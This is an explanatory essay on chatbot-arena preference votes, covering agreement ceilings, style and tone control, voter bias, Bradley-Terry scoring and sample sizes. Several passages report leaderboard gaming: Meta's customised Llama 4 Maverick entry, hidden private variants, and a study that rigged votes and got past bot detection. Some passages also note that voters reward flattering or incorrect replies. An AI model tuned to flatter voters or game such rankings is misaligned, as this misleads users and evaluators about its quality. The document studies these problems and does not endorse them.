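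But a calibrated judge may still be wrong about *p* in every battle. A judge that always gives the first reply a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated in the unanimous world, even though *p* there is always 1 or 0. In the divided world, the same judge would have *p* exactly right every time. Single votes produce the same calibration result in both cases.

One vote is also weak evidence about *p* for its own battle. A vote for the first reply is more likely when *p* is high, but it would still happen one time in ten if *p* were 0.1. An evaluator could need nearly a hundred voters on the same pair of replies to estimate *p* to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence.

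An evaluator can try to get around this by pooling similar battles. For example, 500 battles might each compare a reply that gets a restaurant bill right with one that is friendlier but wrong. If the friendlier reply gets 350 votes, its average *p* is about 0.7. But *p* might be 0.9 when the error is a few cents and 0.2 when it is twenty euros. A model that ignored the size of the error would predict 0.7 for both kinds of battle and still look well calibrated over the whole group.

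Pooled preferences can be very stable even when individual people disagree. *LLMAdBench* (2026) studies how people want chatbots to place advertisements in their replies. It repeatedly split its human data into random halves and estimated placement preferences in each. Split-half reliability was 0.966 for unlabelled advertisements and 0.975 for labelled ones. According to the study, these figures "do not define a human performance ceiling." Similarly, if 70% of voters prefer the first of two replies, both random halves of a large set of votes would give that reply about 70%, although two voters chosen at random would agree only 58% of the time.

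### Small panels make people look more united

When only a few people judge each battle, the share of votes on the larger side tends to overestimate the ceiling, because chance alone usually produces a majority.

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) collected preferences from two groups of five professional designers. Each group compared pairs of images from four AI image generators on criteria such as typography and colour. There were 80 prompts for each of nine criteria. The designers split 5–0 on 17.3% of the pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%.

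From these splits, Zhu and colleagues calculate what they call a leave-one-out ceiling of 0.741. They describe it as the accuracy of a single designer against the majority of the other four. But their formula includes each designer's own vote in the majority, since it gives a 5–0 split a score of 1, a 4–1 split 0.8 and a 3–2 split 0.6. In a 3–2 split, the other four votes are tied 2–2 for a designer on the larger side. If such ties count as half a match, a single designer's accuracy falls to about 0.60.

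The formula would also make random votes look partly predictable. Five people flipping coins would average about 0.69, although nobody could predict an individual flip more than half the time. (The 0.625 that the paper gives as the average for random raters is the chance of a 3–2 split.) Zhu and colleagues' second ceiling, 0.767, assumes a judge who is always right on 5–0 and 4–1 splits and right half the time on 3–2 splits. It has the same problem, because designers voting at random would also get about 0.69.

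Agreement between pairs of people doesn't have this bias. Two votes per battle are enough to estimate *a* if there are many battles. Zhu and colleagues' splits imply that two designers agreed on 57.6% of the pairs, which puts the ceiling for predicting a single designer's choice between 0.58 and 0.69. The reported 0.741 is above that range.

Zhu and colleagues scored models against the majority of five designers, which is easier to predict than an individual designer's choice, so neither the range nor the figure is quite the right limit for those models. If *p*, the chance that a designer prefers the first image, were 0.7 on every pair, a judge that always picked the first image would match single designers 70% of the time and majorities of five about 84% of the time. The best ready-made system matched the designers' majority on 54.3% of pairs, and a small model trained on the designers'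 choices reached 61.1%.

Inoshita found similar uncertainty in GoEmotions, a collection of short texts that people labelled by emotion. Each text had only 3.4 annotators on average. With seven broad classes of emotion, the estimated ceiling ranged from about 61% to 74% depending on the statistical method, so the same classifier could seem to have reached the ceiling or to have plenty of room to improve.

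Even a proper leave-one-out score measures how well a typical person performs, while the ceiling is how well an ideal predictor would perform. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) estimates these two limits separately for models that predict average human ratings. In its analysis, a model can match a typical rater and still do worse than one that predicts the population's average rating perfectly.

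### When someone else judges the battle

Researchers could estimate the ceiling for arena votes by showing old battles to new people. But outside raters, such as the seven in *JudgeProfile*, have to guess what the prompt's writer wanted, so their votes estimate a different vote share.

Chiang and colleagues had experts re-judge arena battles, then compared the experts' judgments with each other, with the original votes and with those of a GPT-4 judge. Each battle was between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo.

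| Agreement between | Battles with Llama-2-13B | Battles with GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| Voter and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voter and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Voter and GPT-4 judge | 75.6% | 75.6% |

In the Llama-2-13B battles, the experts agreed with each other far more often than with the voters. Chiang and colleagues blame this gap mainly on voters' mistakes, which is plausible because the experts checked facts. But the same gap could appear without mistakes if the voters wanted something that the experts couldn't infer from the prompt. For example, two experts might both prefer the politer of two emails to a landlord, when the tenant who wrote the prompt had good reason to want the blunter one.

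For the same reason, the 89.8%, which describes two particular experts, can't be used as *a* in the bracket for arena votes. But the experts can be treated like any other judge when predicting the votes. Expert 2 matched 83.1% of the votes in the GPT-3.5-Turbo battles, so the ceiling for those votes is probably at least about that high, allowing for the small sample.

In the other set, the original voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B 81.2% of the time. Unless ties complicate the comparison, always choosing GPT-4-Turbo without reading any replies would have matched more of those votes than either expert or the GPT-4 judge did.

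The difference between users and outsiders also appears in research on conversational search, where people find information through dialogue. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) compared users' satisfaction ratings with outside assessors' ratings. When the study converted the ratings into pairwise preferences, revising the annotations barely improved agreement between assessors and users, and sometimes made it slightly worse.

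### When the same person judges twice

A second voter can show that people disagree about a battle, but not why they disagree. Asking the same person again gives some evidence of the reason. Suppose the first reply gets 70% of votes because 70% of people always prefer it and the other 30% always prefer the second. Two randomly chosen people would agree 58% of the time, but one person voting twice would always make the same choice.

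Alternatively, each person might choose the first reply in 70% of repeated votes on the same prompt. Two different people would still agree 58% of the time, and so would two votes from the same person. The gap between the same-person and different-person agreement rates therefore measures how much people's lasting tastes differ.

Repeat votes can't fully separate wavering from carelessness. If everyone firmly preferred the first reply but 60% of clicks were random, the first reply would again get 70% of the votes, and one person's two votes would again match 58% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues raise a similar objection to models that treat every inconsistent answer as a weak preference, because such models can't distinguish someone who sees merit in both replies from someone who has no preference.

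The repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* are closer to arena votes than most, because the participants judged replies to their own queries. Over three days, they were less consistent about slight preferences than strong ones:

| First judgment | Same reply preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

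The same bounds apply to repeated votes by one person, if *p* is the chance that this person chooses the first reply each time. An agreement rate of 68% puts the ceiling on a judge's accuracy between 68% and 80%, so even a judge that knew each person's tastes perfectly would fail to predict at least a fifth of their choices. For strong preferences alone, the ceiling is between 74% and 85%.

These limits are approximate. Some mismatches may not be switches from one reply to the other, and with only 75 comparisons, the 68% could easily be off by ten points. The participants also compared replies written with and without access to personal information about them, and the researchers had selected pairs in which this made a substantial difference. Votes in ordinary arena battles could be more or less consistent than these.

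Other repeated judgments are harder to compare with arena votes. When people in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgment and asked whether it was reasonable. The participants were willing to change their choice in 34% of those cases. Some may have noticed a mistake and others may have given in to a persuasive explanation, so the figure doesn't measure how often they would have changed their minds unprompted.

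Inconsistent answers don't necessarily cancel out across many people. In the two datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, the inconsistencies tended to go in particular directions, and leaving out the least consistent raters shifted mean ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale.

People can be much more consistent when the question is less about taste. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two replies were on a five-point scale. They later rated some pairs again with the replies in the opposite order, and no rating changed by more than one point. Staying within one point is easier than choosing the same winner twice, but the result suggests that people can read a pair of replies consistently. Some of the instability in preference votes may therefore come from deciding what to value.

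When a dataset has enough overlapping ratings, statistical methods can estimate how much of the disagreement is noise. Hashimoto, Bernstein and colleagues proposed disagreement deconvolution, which estimates how consistent annotators are with themselves and uses this to separate stable opinions from noise. Inoshita applies a related method to emotion labels, assuming that each annotator sometimes gives an arbitrary answer. This method requires each annotator to label many texts and each text to have several annotators, so it cannot be applied to Arena-140k.

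Even perfect consistency wouldn't prove that a vote reflects what the person wants. Ghafouri and colleagues note that someone who misreads the question the same way every time can still seem reliable. Likewise, a user who overlooks the wrong total on a restaurant bill may well overlook it again three days later.

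## Whether style, audience and gaming make a vote wrong

An influence on a vote is an error only if the voter would disown it on reflection. A user who overlooks a wrong total because the reply is friendly has made a mistake, but one who picks the friendlier of two correct replies may simply want a friendly chatbot. Critics of arenas tend to call both of these bias, along with the effects of length, formatting and the kind of people who vote. An influence is a bias if it consistently pushes the pooled result away from what the analyst wants to measure, even when every voter stands by their choice. An influence that is neither an error nor a bias may just be part of what people want.

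### Length and formatting

A long reply can win because it covers more, looks thorough, or gives the detail the voter asked for. *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced style control, a method meant to subtract the effect of length and formatting from the models' scores.

The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength, *β*, and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds a term for each difference in style:

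log-odds that A wins = *β*<sub>A</sub> − *β*<sub>B</sub> + *γ*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + *γ*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + *γ*<sub>3</sub>*z*<sub>3</sub> + *γ*<sub>4</sub>*z*<sub>4</sub>

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's, so zero means A and B are equally likely to win. The four *z* values measure how far A's reply differs from B's in length, headings, bold text and lists. Each *γ* measures how strongly votes follow the corresponding feature.

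For length, the calculation starts with this ratio:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra words count for much more between two short replies than between two long ones. LMSYS then normalises the ratio so that the coefficients for different features are comparable. The regression estimates every *β* and *γ* together from all the battles, and the adjusted leaderboard ranks models by *β* alone.

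Take the tenant's emails again, where model P wrote 90 words and model Q wrote 270. From Q's side, the ratio is 180/360 = 0.5. Suppose that normalising turns 0.5 into 2, that the length coefficient is 0.25, and that Q is slightly stronger than P, by 0.12. Leaving formatting aside, Q's chances depend on length like this:

| Q's reply | Strength difference | Length term | Log-odds | Q's chance of winning |
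|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as long as P's | 0.12 | +0.50 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Same length | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 53% |
| A third as long | 0.12 | −0.50 | −0.38 | 41% |

If Q nearly always writes three times as much as P, it wins about 65% of their battles, and the ordinary ranking reflects that whole lead. In the adjusted ranking, Q's lead corresponds to a win rate of only 53%. The regression can separate the effect of length from the rest of Q's lead because response lengths vary, both within this pair and across the other models.

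In LMSYS's data, length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Adjusting for length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Longer replies presumably contain more lists, so the list coefficient included some of the effect of length. The length coefficient can include the effect of usefulness in the same way, because usefulness isn't in the regression. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a reply that is both longer and better because it explains its reasoning step by step. Style control would deduct some of the credit for that explanation.

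### What the adjusted score estimates

The adjusted score estimates how a model would do if its replies matched its rivals' in length and formatting. It assumes that each feature affects votes equally for every model and request, and that these features aren't correlated with anything the regression leaves out. The result is hypothetical because nobody has voted on a version of Q that writes ninety-word emails. That version might have to drop the paragraph on tenancy law that may have led some tenants to choose Q.

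Whether to make the adjustment depends on what voters ought to weigh. LMSYS says that the definition of a confounder, a factor to remove, is "to some extent up to our interpretation." The regression applies the same coefficient when someone asks for a packing checklist, where the list is part of the answer, and when someone asks for the capital of Peru and gets five bullet points they probably don't want.

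If the correct verdict is whatever most voters prefer, there is no reason to remove style, because a preference for headings counts as much as any other. If it is what voters would prefer on reflection, style control should remove only the part of the length effect they would reject, but the regression can't separate that part from the rest. If it is factual accuracy, style control removes too little. When a friendly reply with the wrong total for a restaurant bill beats an equally long, curt reply with the right one, the win still counts in full.

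Choosing between the adjusted and unadjusted scores is easier with a specific purpose in mind. A company that plans to impose its own length limit and formatting on a model has good reason to prefer the adjusted score. The unadjusted score is probably more useful to someone who will use the chatbot without such changes.

Style control also changes only the models' scores, not the votes in Arena-140k, so a judge scored against those votes still gains by predicting that the longer reply will win. LMArena found that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time. This suggests that its voters have lasting tastes in style, though a lasting habit of skimming could produce the same stability.

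### Tone, flattery and citations

Arena later extended the method to emojis and tone. A language model labelled the tone of each conversation's replies on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, ignoring what the user had written. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

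Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suspects that this reflects requests such as "Roast me", where the user asks to be insulted. Tone is part of the task there, and it may also be when somebody is upset and wants comfort, but it is harder to see why a cheerful answer to a tax question should win.

Style also matters more for some tasks than others. In *VisionArena*, a collection of conversations about images, style heavily influenced votes on open-ended requests such as captions and humour. The quality of a joke depends a lot on how the model tells it, so controlling for style could remove much of what the user was judging.

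Flattery is harder to assess because it isn't the same as a positive tone. Arena's "very positive" label covers highly encouraging replies, whether the user's essay is good or bad. A student who asks for criticism before handing in a weak essay, then votes for the reply that calls it brilliant, has voted against their own purpose. The same vote wouldn't go against the purpose of a student who only wanted encouragement, even though the praise would be just as undeserved.

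Citations raise a similar problem. In the painkiller example, a link to a health agency would be a good reason to trust a reply if the page supports the claim. A voter who never opens the link is rewarding the appearance of support. This is sometimes a sensible shortcut, since a reply with sources is easier to check, but it fails when the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. The vote doesn't record whether the voter opened the link. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the effects of style in its search arena, where models search the web, differed from those in ordinary chat. In August 2025 Arena therefore went back to unadjusted scores for search while it studied the effects. The entry doesn't name the features responsible, though links are an obvious candidate.

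### Who votes

An unrepresentative audience doesn't make individual votes wrong. If programmers cast most of the votes and like terse replies, a ranking from their votes correctly describes what those programmers like. It becomes biased when somebody presents it as the general public's taste.

The audience also changes whenever the website does. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of the sessions in which people chat with a single model into battles between two random models, and in May it began counting those votes. The prompts in these battles are longer and harder than usual, and more of them involve coding. Arena warned that scores might shift slightly as it added the earlier votes. The leaderboard now reflects a different mixture of people and requests, though the change did not make older votes any less correct.

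The video arena used to let members of its Discord chat server vote on the results of other people's prompts. Since it moved to the website, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote.

Removing votes also changes the mixture. In July 2025, Arena strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which limits the number of votes kept on the most frequent ones and removes about 10% of all votes. Votes on a popular riddle can be as honest as any others, but Arena discards some of them so that one riddle doesn't count too heavily. In doing so, Arena is deciding which requests the ranking should represent.

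Since November 2025 there have also been separate leaderboards for eight occupational fields and for "expert" prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total. These leaderboards select prompts by what they contain, not by who wrote them, so a tenant and a property lawyer who ask about the same deposit could both end up under "Legal & Government".

### Position on the screen and in the session

Among these influences, a preference for the reply on the left comes about the closest to pure error, since almost nobody would defend it on reflection. Arena found this preference in battles that grew out of single-model chats, and in May 2026 it added a term to the regression to correct for it. Even without that term, the preference largely averages out of a ranking if each model appears on the left about half the time, but it remains in the individual votes that researchers use as labels.

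The effect of a vote's position in a session is more complicated, because the models in later battles continue from an earlier winning reply. LMArena computed scores on Arena-140k from only the first vote in each session, then from all votes. Including the later votes lowered the scores of every Gemini model, and o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and one of the Qwen3 models also fell noticeably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick rose.

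LMArena then looked at later battles in which a Gemini model had written the previous winning reply. In these battles, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined much less from the first vote to the second, and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined even less. LMArena concludes that Gemini models do better when they continue from other Gemini models' replies. The same approach gave mixed results for OpenAI's models.

Another possible explanation is that a voter who has just chosen a Gemini model's reply may like the way Gemini models write. Both explanations could be true, and the comparison can't separate them.

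These shifts undermine the idea of one fixed ranking of models by preference. The models that people like best for opening a conversation may not be the ones they like best for continuing one that another model started. The shifts don't show that anyone's preference was unstable, because the later battles involved different replies and a more specific task, and only people who carried on after their first vote took part. A tenant who first picks a plain email from P and then picks R's revision over S's has not contradicted the first choice.

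By May 2026, Arena was treating part of this effect as a bias. In battles from single-model chats, a model had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies. The new regression removes that advantage, which makes the comparison between models fairer. But the tenant may have good reason to prefer a revision that keeps the tone of the original email, and a judge that predicts this preference isn't wrong.

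### Careless and dishonest votes

Some votes have nothing to do with the replies. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* tested how much such votes could distort a ranking, using a public set of 55,000 arena votes that it assumed to be genuine. It replaced some votes with random ones in one experiment and rigged some in favour of a chosen model in another.

| Model | Original rank | With 10% random votes | With 10% rigged votes |
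|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 41 | 29 |

Small changes in rank are easy to produce and may not mean much. Llama-2-7b fell two places even when 1% of the votes were rigged in its favour. The 10% figure is also hypothetical, since nobody has measured how many arena users vote at random.

To rig an anonymous vote, an attacker has to recognise the target model's writing. The study correctly identified 91% to 100% of replies from models whose internal probabilities were available. In October 2024, its researchers also got past the site's bot detection and submitted automated votes, all ties to avoid distorting the data. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimated that roughly a thousand votes could change a simulated arena ranking if the site had no defences.

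A rigged vote is a false report of a preference, so it is wrong in a way that a vote for the longer reply isn't. But the two are hard to tell apart. In *Challenges*, four computer science students with unlimited time assessed replies to broad questions, such as how to improve education. Their agreement on criteria such as reasoning and writing style ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If careful readers disagree this much, disagreement with other voters is poor evidence of carelessness. *Challenges* also argues that sincere but divided votes aren't noise, because they show that the models are about equally good on those questions.

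It describes spotting bad voters from their whole record as more promising, and notes that Chatbot Arena was already comparing each user's votes with historical patterns in 2024. In September 2025, Arena added a filter that removes votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous. The announcement doesn't describe the test. Depending on how it works, the filter might also remove votes from a few people with sincere but unusual tastes.

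### Surge AI's audit

Surge AI's criticism is much harsher. It analysed 500 arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, which it calls "52% wrong". Surge sells human annotation, so it has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid votes are unreliable.

In one of Surge's two examples, the winning reply claims that a 9-inch round cake tin is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round tin has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so swapping them without adjusting the recipe would leave far too much batter or far too little. In the other example, the winning reply misplaces a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. Judged by accuracy, both votes are wrong, and a baker who relied on the first reply would presumably agree. Surge says that users skim for two seconds and don't check facts, but it gives no measurements of reading time.

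The 52% is harder to interpret because Surge doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who judged them, or how it treated ties. If every vote had a winner and Surge always picked one too, random clicking would produce disagreement about half the time. Taken literally, then, the 52% means the votes had no useful relation to Surge's judgments. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment in which Berkeley graduate students re-judged arena battles and matched the original voters 73% to 83% of the time. Surge may have looked at closer contests or counted ties as disagreements, or its reviewers may have had different tastes. The two examples show that some voters reward false claims, but we can't estimate how many from the 52%.

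### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta promoted its new model Llama 4 Maverick with an LMArena score of 1417, earned by an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). It ranked fifth with style control. The standard version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which its replies were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the rules didn't specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental" but hadn't warned that the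 result didn't apply to the public version. Meta denied a separate allegation that it had trained on test data. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later conceded that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

The experimental model may really have been the second most popular with those voters, and none of this shows that their votes were insincere. Using its rank to advertise another model misled people. Style control wouldn't have prevented that, since it lowered the experimental model by only three places.

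### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

Meta had other private entries besides the experimental Maverick. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 anonymous Meta models on the arena in March 2025, shortly before the Llama 4 release. A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck, because the highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average. Several of the authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this interest.

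To demonstrate the effect, they secretly entered the same model twice. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that could hide the lower score would benefit from the noise. With errors this large, the higher of two identical entries' scores would be about six points too high on average.

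Arena argues more persuasively that such luck fades as new votes arrive. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero with more votes. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggests a larger gain, but their paper reports its size inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena adds that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues chose themselves.

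If the variants really differ, some of the gain will last. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, and a developer would release the one that voters liked more. Arena considers this a benefit because it says a good benchmark should help developers find their best models. Singh and colleagues worry that developers will end up with models that suit the arena but are no better elsewhere.

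Companies that run their own models on the arena receive the prompts users send to those models and can train on them. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test built from arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It gained little on other tasks. Arena objects that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the experiment is not evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues note that the test's results correlate closely with the arena's. Even if human voters reacted the same way, their votes would be just as sincere, but they would be weaker evidence of how good the model is at other tasks.

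Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Arena rejected a figure of 8.8% for open-source models' share of the arena and gave 40.9% for open models. Singh and colleagues' own estimates are 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for those whose developers release only the trained weights. These add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena has since changed several of its rules. It now tags scores from anonymous testing as "preliminary" until enough votes arrive after the public release. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires developers who want an early listing to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had disappeared from battles without notice. But it hasn't adopted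 their main proposals, to publish every private score and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for instance to three. Developers can still test as many variants as the system has room for, and Arena gives them the results privately.

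## How votes are pooled into a ranking of models

Arena combines all of a model's battles into a single score, so a developer that wants a high rank has to win votes on many different prompts. Hardly any two voters have judged the same pair of replies. The ranking that people often treat as the crowd's consensus therefore reflects, at most, agreement about which models tend to write replies that people like.

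### From votes to scores

Arena computes its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things that people compare in pairs. It is the regression behind style control without the terms for length and formatting, so chatbot *i*'s chance of beating chatbot *j* depends only on the difference between their strengths, *β*<sub>i</sub> and *β*<sub>j</sub>:

Pr(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*β*<sub>i</sub> − *β*<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

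The analyst looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Leaving ties aside, let *y*<sub>t</sub> be 1 if the first model won battle *t* and 0 if the second did, and let *π*<sub>t</sub> be the formula's probability that the first would win. The best strengths are those that maximise the log-likelihood:

ℓ(*β*) = Σ<sub>t</sub> [*y*<sub>t</sub> ln *π*<sub>t</sub> + (1 − *y*<sub>t</sub>) ln(1 − *π*<sub>t</sub>)]

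Suppose model F beats model G in 64 of 100 battles and there are no other data. The log-likelihood is highest when the formula gives F a 64% chance of winning, so F's estimated strength exceeds G's by ln(64/36), or about 0.575.

Leaderboards show these strengths on a scale borrowed from chess. Multiplying a strength by 400/ln 10 (about 173.7) and adding a constant gives a score *s* in points, and the formula becomes:

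Pr(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(*s*<sub>i</sub> − *s*<sub>j</sub>)/400</sup>)

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. F's lead over G is 0.575 × 173.7, or 100 points. To convert this lead back to a probability, we divide 100 by 400 to get 0.25. Since 10<sup>−0.25</sup> is about 0.56, F's chance of beating G is 1/(1 + 0.56), or 64%.

The constant is arbitrary, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. Arena's leaderboard history shows the average score of the top five text models rising from just over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. Taken literally, a 500-point gap means the newer models have about a 95% chance of beating the older ones.

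The formula also predicts results for pairs of models that have never been compared. If G beats a third model, H, in 64% of their battles, then H is 100 points below G and 200 below F, so F should beat H 76% of the time. If F and H are then compared and F wins only 65% of their battles, no set of three strengths fits all the results exactly. At the best fit, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number, but the predictions for particular pairs can be off.

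The compromise depends on which pairs meet most often. Arena deliberately matches models of similar strength, so Chiang and colleagues weighted each vote by one divided by the probability of drawing that pair, to score the models as if every pair met equally often. They also used confidence intervals that remain valid in large samples even if the formula is wrong. If it is wrong, the intervals are for the best compromise scores, which may still give the wrong odds for a particular pair.

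Arena originally used Elo scores, which change a little after each battle. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, explain that scores updated this way don't converge to the true values. Scores fitted to all the votes together do converge to them, provided that true values exist. LMArena now produces its leaderboards with its open-source code, *Arena-Rank*, which fits Bradley-Terry models. It reports each model's score and rank, with a range of ranks to show the uncertainty.

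### A precise ranking of nearly equal models

A score summarises how often a model wins, given the arena's prompts, voters and opponents. With enough votes, the score can be very precise even if each vote is close to a coin flip.

If two models are 20 points apart, the stronger one should win 52.9% of their battles. If 100,000 votes with a winner split this way, a 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 18 to 22 points, leaving almost no doubt about the models' order. But someone who always guessed that the stronger model won would be wrong 47% of the time.

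The weaker model may have written the better reply to many of the prompts or suited some voters' tastes better, so those 47,100 votes for it aren't necessarily mistakes.

### Related models

If the Bradley-Terry formula is right, it can predict how often one model beats another from their votes against other opponents alone. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on the older public log of 1.8 million votes and found that it fails for related models. For example, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B are a larger and a smaller model of the same generation from Meta. Based on their results against the same opponents, the larger one should win 60.3% of their battles. It won 64.7% of the 7,797 votes with a winner, which implies a rating gap of 105 points instead of 73.

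A likely reason is that voters have less to disagree about when replies are similar. If two versions of one chatbot split a restaurant bill in the same friendly tone, but only one gets the total right, most people who check the sum will choose the correct one. If either version were compared with a curt rival, some voters would choose by tone instead.

Suppose a voter's liking for a reply equals the model's strength plus a random amount with variance *σ*². If the random amounts for two replies have correlation *ρ*, their difference has variance 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*). Related models probably have a higher *ρ*, so comparisons between them are less random and the stronger model wins more consistently.

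Bakshi and colleagues sorted pairs of models by relationship before looking at the votes. They then added a multiplier, *k*, to the formula:

log-odds that *i* beats *j* = *k*(*β*<sub>i</sub> − *β*<sub>j</sub>)

*k* is 1 for unrelated models. A higher *k* means votes are more one-sided than the ordinary scores imply. For example, a *k* of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate from 70% to 76%.

| Relationship | Older log, ties dropped (95% interval) | Older log, ties as half wins | Arena-140k, ties dropped |
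|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Other models from the same lab | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.06 | 1.17 |

The effect looks real, but its size depends on how the analyst counts ties. Versions of one model tie in 44% of their votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models, so counting ties as half wins pulls the results between those versions closer to even. Arena-140k suggests the same effect, but it has too few votes to establish each multiplier separately. In that release, votes were also more one-sided between models with more similar wording, which would fit voters deciding on the few remaining differences.

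The ordinary scores slightly understated the gap between related models. On votes that Bakshi and colleagues held back from the fit, the predicted log-odds for these pairs were about 9% too close to zero (even odds). In a typical related pair, the stronger model wins about 62% of the time, and correcting the error changes the predicted win rate by only about one percentage point. But a lab comparing a new version with the old one may be looking for a difference that small.

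Direct votes between the two versions avoid the problem. In simulations, Bakshi and colleagues compared them with the same number of votes against unrelated opponents:

| Votes with a winner | Typical error, direct votes | Typical error, votes against other opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 percentage points | 5.8 |
| 300 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

About 260 direct votes reduce the typical error to 3 points. With votes against other opponents, the error never falls much below 2.5 points, because the odds estimated from them stay wrong however many votes are added. The simulations assume that the multipliers are correct and ignore ties. If 44% of battles ended in a tie, collecting 260 votes with a winner would take about 460 battles. A typical error of 3 points is too large to show that a version with a true win rate of 52% is better than its predecessor.

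### How many votes a small lead needs

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the number of direct votes needed to detect a lead. Let *δ* be the stronger model's win rate minus ½. For a 90% chance of detecting the lead, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models are equal, the number is approximately

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4*δ*²) ≈ 2.63 / *δ*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 1.28 from the 90% chance. Because *δ* is squared, halving the lead quadruples the number of votes. Combining this with Arena's point scale gives:

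| Lead in points | Stronger model's win rate | Direct votes needed, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | About 12,700 |
| 20 | 52.9% | About 3,200 |
| 50 | 57.1% | About 515 |
| 100 | 64.0% | About 134 |
| 200 | 76.0% | About 39 |

Lee examined 34 pairs of Arena models that had at least 200 votes with a winner. In six of them, the stronger model won at most 60% of the time. The median win rate among those six was 57.2%, a lead that takes about 506 votes to detect. A study with 200 votes would often miss such a lead, and missing it wouldn't mean that the models were equally good.

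Lee suggests running a pilot to estimate the lead before deciding how many votes to collect. In one example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, which leads to a target of 731 votes. But the pilot is too small to support such an exact target. Its 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the true win rate could easily be 50% or 65%.

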